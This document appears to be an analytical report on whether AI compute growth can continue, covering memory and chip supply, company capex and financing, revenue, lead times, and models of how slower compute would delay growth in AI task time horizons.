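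Building more factories will not increase memory output in proportion. HBM takes more production steps than ordinary memory, and SK hynix says it is getting harder to fit more bits on each wafer. Some customers reportedly plan to stretch the supply by using stacks of eight memory dies instead of 12. The same number of dies would then make 1.5 times as many stacks, but each stack would hold a third less data unless the dies held more.

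At first, buyers could easily afford higher memory prices. Doubling the price of HBM in 2025 would have added about $30 billion to the costs of companies whose capital spending exceeded $400 billion. Memory has since become a much larger expense. SK hynix's unaudited sales for the third quarter of 2026 were $78.3 billion, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). That total, which includes ordinary memory and storage, was more than four times the total a year earlier, and 80% of it was operating profit. Much of the increase must come from higher prices, because no memory maker can expand production that quickly. Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar don't yet reflect these prices. If prices remain high, spending will have to grow faster than the table suggests.

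Processor wafers have been easier to get. In 2025 the four chip designers used only about 12% of the most advanced wafers, and most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. AI companies could therefore get more by outbidding other customers, but not indefinitely. If their needs doubled every year while total supply grew by 20%, their share would reach a third in 2027 and more than half in 2028. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious constraint as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone makers also use.

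TSMC is expanding, but more slowly than its customers are increasing their spending. It expects sales to grow by 44% in 2026 and has kept its budget for factories and equipment at $60–64 billion. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects and that analysts forecast a 2027 budget of $75–90 billion. TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028.

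### Who pays?

Most of the money so far has come from a few very large technology companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital expenditure rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure must still be partly a forecast. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth from then to 2030. If spending stayed flat, the computing power these companies buy each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, by 37% to 49%.

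The analysts' forecasts have been unreliable. In January they expected about $485 billion for 2026, and by July they expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The plateau they expect may mean only that few of them want to predict further growth so far ahead.

These companies are running out of their own cash to invest. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses produce before investment. Since 2023, capex had grown by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If these trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

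The date is uncertain by about a quarter either way, and the figures come from company filings that auditors check only once a year. The analysis also assumes that the investment will not speed up cash flow growth. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% in the year to March 2026, faster than the combined trend. But Amazon spent nearly all of that cash on capex, so its free cash flow, which is what remains, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

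Companies that spend more cash than they bring in can keep going by borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life.

How long this can last depends on how fast the gap between capex and operating cash flow grows. Suppose both equal about $777 billion in 2026. If each keeps growing at its trend, the companies will need about $365 billion in outside funding in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. If capex instead matches analysts' forecasts, they will need about $145 billion in 2027. Investors could probably supply either amount for 2027, but a trillion dollars a year would be much harder to raise.

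AI developers have less cash and depend more on lenders. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo then committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection, which is also repaid last.

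Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers. Recent deals support this conclusion: lenders provided nearly $50 billion against future revenue, most of it backed by Broadcom or Google. However, both companies profit when Anthropic buys more equipment. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales at the same time as it had to pay Anthropic's lenders. Such guarantees make loans cheaper but concentrate the risk in a few suppliers.

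### Is revenue growing fast enough?

Developers have to order computing power before they know how much their customers will use. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that small differences in weekly or monthly growth produce very different outcomes one or two years later, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports. A company that grows by 10% a month is almost ten times as large after two years, while one that grows by 8% is about six times as large. A company that orders enough computing power for 10% growth but grows by only 8% could go bankrupt. Ordering too little can disrupt service. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was short of capacity and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages.

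So far, demand has mostly exceeded what developers planned for. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. An unnamed source told Reuters that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was about $25 billion in February, and Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September. None of these figures is audited, and a company's annualised revenue can be well above its actual revenue for a full year.

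If the figures are right, both companies' revenue grew in 2026 at least as fast as the 3.4 to 3.6 times a year needed to increase training compute fivefold. Growth at that rate can't last long. At 3.5 times a year, their combined revenue of $135 billion would pass $1.6 trillion in two years and $5.7 trillion in three, around a twentieth of the world economy.

Dubach puts direct AI revenue at about 15% of AI capex and cites an estimate that the industry needs $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its investments. He gives actual revenue as $50–100 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic together have since exceeded. Comparing revenue with the yearly cost of the equipment is also more informative than comparing it with the full purchase price. Spread over five years, the capex of 2024 to 2026 costs about $290 billion a year, roughly twice the two companies' combined revenue. Some of that equipment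 supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and other companies also earn money from AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have to cover staff and other expenses too, so revenue still needs to grow considerably to pay for what has already been built.

Shares in technology companies fell sharply in October 2026 because investors had doubts about returns on AI spending, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). SK hynix's finance chief acknowledged that large customers were looking more closely at the returns and timing of their projects, but he expected investment to continue.

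### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Larger projects take longer, even with enough money. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that this alone would slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, so investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next one. Larger steps take longer to produce those returns.

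| What a developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

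Over this range, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

The delay is so long because it builds up with each 2.2-fold increase. Such an increase is about a third of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each one takes about four months longer than the one before. OpenAI needs a little over five of them to reach a trillion dollars. If the first takes one year, the second 1.3 years, the third 1.7 years and so on, the total is about nine years.

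The result depends heavily on the assumed lead times. Epoch AI says a tenfold increase might add only four months, and by the same calculation OpenAI would then reach a trillion dollars in early 2032. The argument also applies to a developer's total computing power, and Epoch AI thought the part used for training could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to it.

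Much depends on whether investors wait for results. Anthropic's lenders committed money for buildings before construction began, when the company's revenue was a fraction of the planned investment. Developers also build large sites in overlapping phases. At New Carlisle, Amazon was preparing land for 14 more buildings in February 2026, before it had finished the first 18. Capex grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, while the argument would suggest the opposite.

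Some lead times have also been shorter than in the table. TSMC announced its additional 3-nanometre factory in October 2026 and plans to start production within about 20 months, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for a new factory. However, TSMC probably began planning before the announcement, and expanding at an existing location is easier than starting at a new one.

Other evidence supports the argument. New Carlisle's next large expansion should open in March 2028, 17 months after the previous one, and would roughly double the site's computing capacity, which is growth of only about 1.7 times a year. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, June 2026) forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

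Suppliers also expand in steps. SK hynix will speed up construction of its factory buildings but open the clean rooms in phases and install equipment as demand develops, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (권 and 박, 2026). This protects the company if AI spending falls, but if demand rises suddenly, it cannot make more memory until it has installed and tested more equipment.

SK hynix expects the market for AI data centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 37% to 49% a year, new computing capacity would roughly double each year, compared with growth of 2.5 times since 2024. Revenue could rise faster than that and let developers pay more for each chip, but higher prices cannot make a memory factory planned for 2029 start production in 2027.

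## What would slower compute growth do to forecasts of AI progress?

If spending and chip supply grow more slowly than training compute has, its growth will eventually have to slow too. Forecasters disagree much more about what happens in the 2030s than about how large the biggest training run of 2030 could be.

### How large could a run be in 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would use 10,000 times the estimated compute for GPT-4, an increase that Epoch AI compares to the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4. For each constraint, Epoch AI estimated how much of the limited resource one run could use and how large a run this would allow.

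| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | n/a | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. Its power estimates now look low. It expected US AI data centres to have about 30 GW by 2030, but the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 could already draw that much, and about half of them are probably in the US. The Colossus 2 data centre needs about 1.7 GW, just below the low end of the 2 to 5 GW that Epoch AI thought a single site could have by 2030.

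The chip estimate is harder to judge. Its central value was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run. All manufacturers together had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will reach about 340 million by the end of 2028, and a run using 100 million would need 29% of them.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that training compute will keep growing by a factor of four to five each year, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest models in 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most likely reasons the outcome could differ.

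Sustaining 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute will be harder than reaching 10²⁹ FLOP. According to the report, a leading run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts, and that capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year for five years, one run would need about 70% of all capacity. But 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Runs could reach it by growing 2.9-fold a year for five years from July 2025, and one run would then need about 8% of capacity.

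*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, seems much more pessimistic. Its author calculates that the computing power of leading training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grows 2.35-fold. A system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which the author considers borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which would require AI to become a transformative commercial success first. Without that success, spending would stop growing, and compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

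Yet the post implies nearly the same training compute for 2030 as *AI in 2030* does. The author expects 2028 systems to train models with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and growth of 1.4 times a year would raise that to about 10²⁹ by 2030.

So far the hardware has roughly followed these forecasts. The post predicted 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the Abilene site in 2026, and the site reached about 1.0 × 10²¹ on 1 November. The next step looks harder, because the system forecast for 2028 would equal 15 million H100s, while the largest site that Epoch AI expects by the middle of that year would equal about 2.7 million, assuming Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power. Newer chips would raise that figure, but hardly fivefold, so a developer would probably have to link several sites.

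Training runs are less clearly on trend. More than a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI. At fivefold annual growth, the leading run of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the speculative LessWrong figure for that year. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in under 100 days if all of it were used, so a shortage of chips at one site need not explain why no larger run was known. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in training in 2026 because of safety decisions, not hardware limits.

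### After 2030

Several readers of *Slowdown After 2028* questioned its growth rate of 1.4 times a year. One suggested that chip output could keep growing 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of silicon 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. The author replied that even the largest possible saving would happen only once and would bring the date forward by less than three years.

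If chips have stopped improving, as Dettmers believes, the slowdown would be sharper, because flat spending would buy the same computing power every year. A developer's total computing power could still grow for several years, as long as the developer bought new chips faster than it retired old ones.

Data could also become scarce. The post estimates that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model might train best on 240 tokens per active parameter, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but much of the web is low quality. Images, video and model-generated text could fill the gap if they prove as useful for training.

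### From compute to the length of tasks

Forecasting the effect of slower compute growth on AI progress requires a measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software. The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

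Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it grows in proportion to compute growth. They start from the idea that ability depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. In the form that fits the data, the time horizon is

Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

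so its growth rate is

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate makes each doubling take twice as long. For example, halving a rate of fourfold growth a year gives twofold growth a year.

The next step explains where algorithmic progress comes from. Researchers have to test ideas, and tests need compute. Whitfill and colleagues write E for the compute that goes into experiments and use a standard economic model of research:

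improvement in A per year = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If training and experiments both keep a fixed share of a developer's research compute, they grow at the same rate g, and

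g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Growth in the time horizon is proportional to compute growth, g, so halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. This is because the slowdown reduces both the size of training runs and the number of experiments that make the next run more efficient.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from data that γ is 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, fourfold annual compute growth would double AI's time horizon every 6.8 months, very close to METR's estimate of seven.

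### Testing the first half of the argument

To measure γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

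A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within the groups, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened at the highest compute levels, possibly because Meta used the same text for all its models and so trained the largest one on too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. At the estimated slope, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

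This evidence is limited because there are only 30 data points and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. Some flattening also remained after the correction. When they allowed for it, they forecast longer delays from a compute slowdown, because each doubling of the time horizon then takes more compute than the last.

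More importantly, the test measures only how compute affects ability when algorithms stay the same. The forecast also depends on algorithms improving more slowly when developers have less compute for experiments, and the test provides no evidence of that.

### How long would the delays be?

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Models reach a given task length later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

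Forecasts depend just as much on the starting point, which has changed. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, so month-long tasks would be about 14 months away. If compute growth halved immediately, they would be 27 months away.

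The table extends this example to other growth rates and to a work-year of 2,000 hours. It assumes that the four-month doubling time corresponds to fivefold compute growth and that any slowdown takes effect immediately.

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time | 16 to 167 hours | 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 2.5 times | 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |
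| 2.2 times (half the rate) | 8 months | 27 months | 56 months |
| 1.4 times | 19 months | 65 months | 133 months |

If compute keeps growing until 2028, as in OpenAI's plans, the first row applies until then. Models would complete month-long tasks in mid-2027, before the slowdown began, so the four-year delay at 50% reliability would disappear. Year-long tasks would follow around the second half of 2028, just as the slowdown started. The slowdown would mainly delay longer tasks and tasks that need higher reliability.

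A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have.

### Has progress followed compute since 2024?

If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, their faster doubling since 2024 should have come with faster growth in compute. In METR's January 2026 data, time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and other estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' values, a four-month doubling time requires compute to grow about tenfold a year.

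By Epoch AI's count, growth in the world's chip supply slowed after 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year, just as AI progress sped up.

This does not refute the argument, because it measures worldwide supply rather than one developer's research compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total stock grew threefold in 2025. Anthropic's compute probably grew faster still, and the company reportedly doubled its spending on compute between the first and second quarters of 2026. These totals include chips that serve users, so research compute may have grown at a different rate.

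Still, OpenAI's fourfold growth is far short of tenfold, so something other than the amount of compute must have contributed to the faster progress, at least at OpenAI. The most obvious candidate is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which spread through the industry from late 2024 and made models much better at long tasks. The chips that developers rushed to buy in 2023 may also have had a delayed effect. The measurements are also uncertain, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

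The link between compute and the time horizon can change, as it has since 2024. This period provides little evidence about what happens when compute growth slows, because the leading developers have not yet gone through such a slowdown. The historical correlation could also exist partly because better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute.

How soon a slowdown affects the leading developers depends on their share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI calculates that once they have no more chips to take from others, industry spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep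 growing fourfold a year.

### Could better software make up the difference?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects most of those in the table. The last column shows how fast the time horizon would double if compute stopped growing but software kept improving at the same rate. The baseline is a four-month doubling time with fivefold compute growth.

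| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time with compute flat |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 20 months |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5 times | 11 months |
| Pretraining, older estimate | 3 times | 10 months |
| All of training, Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 7 months |

On most of these estimates, software alone would sustain about 35% to 60% of the recent rate of progress. The uncertainty is larger than the table shows. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 3.5-fold a year runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

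The first two rows show a further problem. If algorithms improve faster for large models than for small ones, some innovations help only at large scale. Part of the apparent progress in software then depends on growth in compute, and that part would disappear if training runs stopped getting larger.

The strongest reason to expect software improvements to sustain AI progress is that AI increasingly does AI research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February.

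Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough to speed up progress even if human labour and training compute stay fixed. Their calculation can be followed for a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency:

1. The improvement raises model ability by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
2. Each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so research effort rises by about 0.6%.
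3. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 0.6% more effort eventually produces about 0.6% more efficiency.

Each round is smaller than the last, so the process fades. It would sustain itself only if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Below that threshold, the feedback can still amplify progress. If the rounds continue at the same ratio, they turn the original 1% into about 2.4%. But the amplified growth depends on outside inputs such as compute and researchers, and it slows when growth in those inputs slows.

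This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as the 2026 estimate suggests, the same amount of research produces about twice as much progress, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the present 9%. In the other direction, research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since coding agents spread, so each unit of effort may produce less than Cunningham and colleagues assume. The 9% also comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, and research speeds up by less than that if engineers have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

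The pace of progress also cannot establish whether AI development is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification.

### Experiments need chips too

If AI agents multiply the number of researchers but the chips for experiments stay the same, ideas will have to wait to be tested. The model of Whitfill and colleagues takes this to the extreme by leaving out both human and AI researchers. When compute for experiments is fixed, the modelled rate of algorithmic progress halves after 1 ÷ (β × g_A) years. That is about ten months if efficiency starts out tripling every year and doubling the experiments doubles the immediate pace of discovery. The commenter who expected a delayed slowdown guessed that the delay would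 be two to three years, even if companies also stopped hiring.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model that includes human researchers. If staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two- to threefold a year. At those rates, the same formula gives a reduction of about 36% to 40%, assuming compute had been growing fourfold a year.

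Agents may also help with only part of the work. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling until someone improves the other. Gains in utilisation are similarly limited. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows.

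Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that several prominent researchers think AI agents have so far made only the easy improvements. A METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, supports this view. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, or about 4% per improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record of March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, so the test is weak evidence of how they would do on newer problems.

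The effect of slower compute growth on AI progress depends heavily on how large useful experiments have to be. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, every gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test ideas near the size of the leading models, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Research on how well labour can replace experimental compute has been inconclusive.

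In a 2026 METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill's 2025 forecast assumed no such acceleration, so it is best read as an estimate of the delay if software cannot replace compute.

### Competing uses for the same chips

A developer's chips also have to serve users, run experiments and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. *AI in 2030* estimates that large developers use 60% to 80% of their compute for inference and the rest for training and research. In 2024, the final training runs that produce released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If both estimates apply to the same company, its final runs use 2% to 4% of its total compute.

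Epoch AI doubts that inference will crowd out training. Over a wide range, developers who use ten times as much compute to train a model can get answers of the same quality with about a tenth of the inference compute. A company that uses 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training could instead use 10 on each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. A company that wants to use its chips well therefore has a reason to increase both together. It also needs the revenue from inference to pay for the next training run.

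Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, because most of the computation goes into generating text. It also reduces the need for human data. DeepSeek's R1 model started from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, and generated trillions of tokens from them. But chips that are generating attempts at solving problems can't be used for pretraining at the same time.

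Competition for compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning matters more when compute grows slowly. If a developer moves half of its pretraining compute to reinforcement learning, pretraining returns to its old level in about five months when total compute grows fivefold a year, but in about two years when it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year.

The use of AI in research is still a small expense. At $600 each per working day, a thousand OpenAI researchers would use about $150 million of AI a year, compared with the $50 billion the company planned to spend on compute in 2026. However, some researchers may use much more than the median, and spending rose about fourfold between June and August.

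A developer that can't get more chips could still enlarge its biggest run by taking compute from experiments. Raising final training from 10% to 50% of its research compute would make the run five times as large. Based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, that would roughly double the time horizon, but only once. The shift would also leave 44% less compute for experiments, so the algorithms for the next model would probably improve more slowly.
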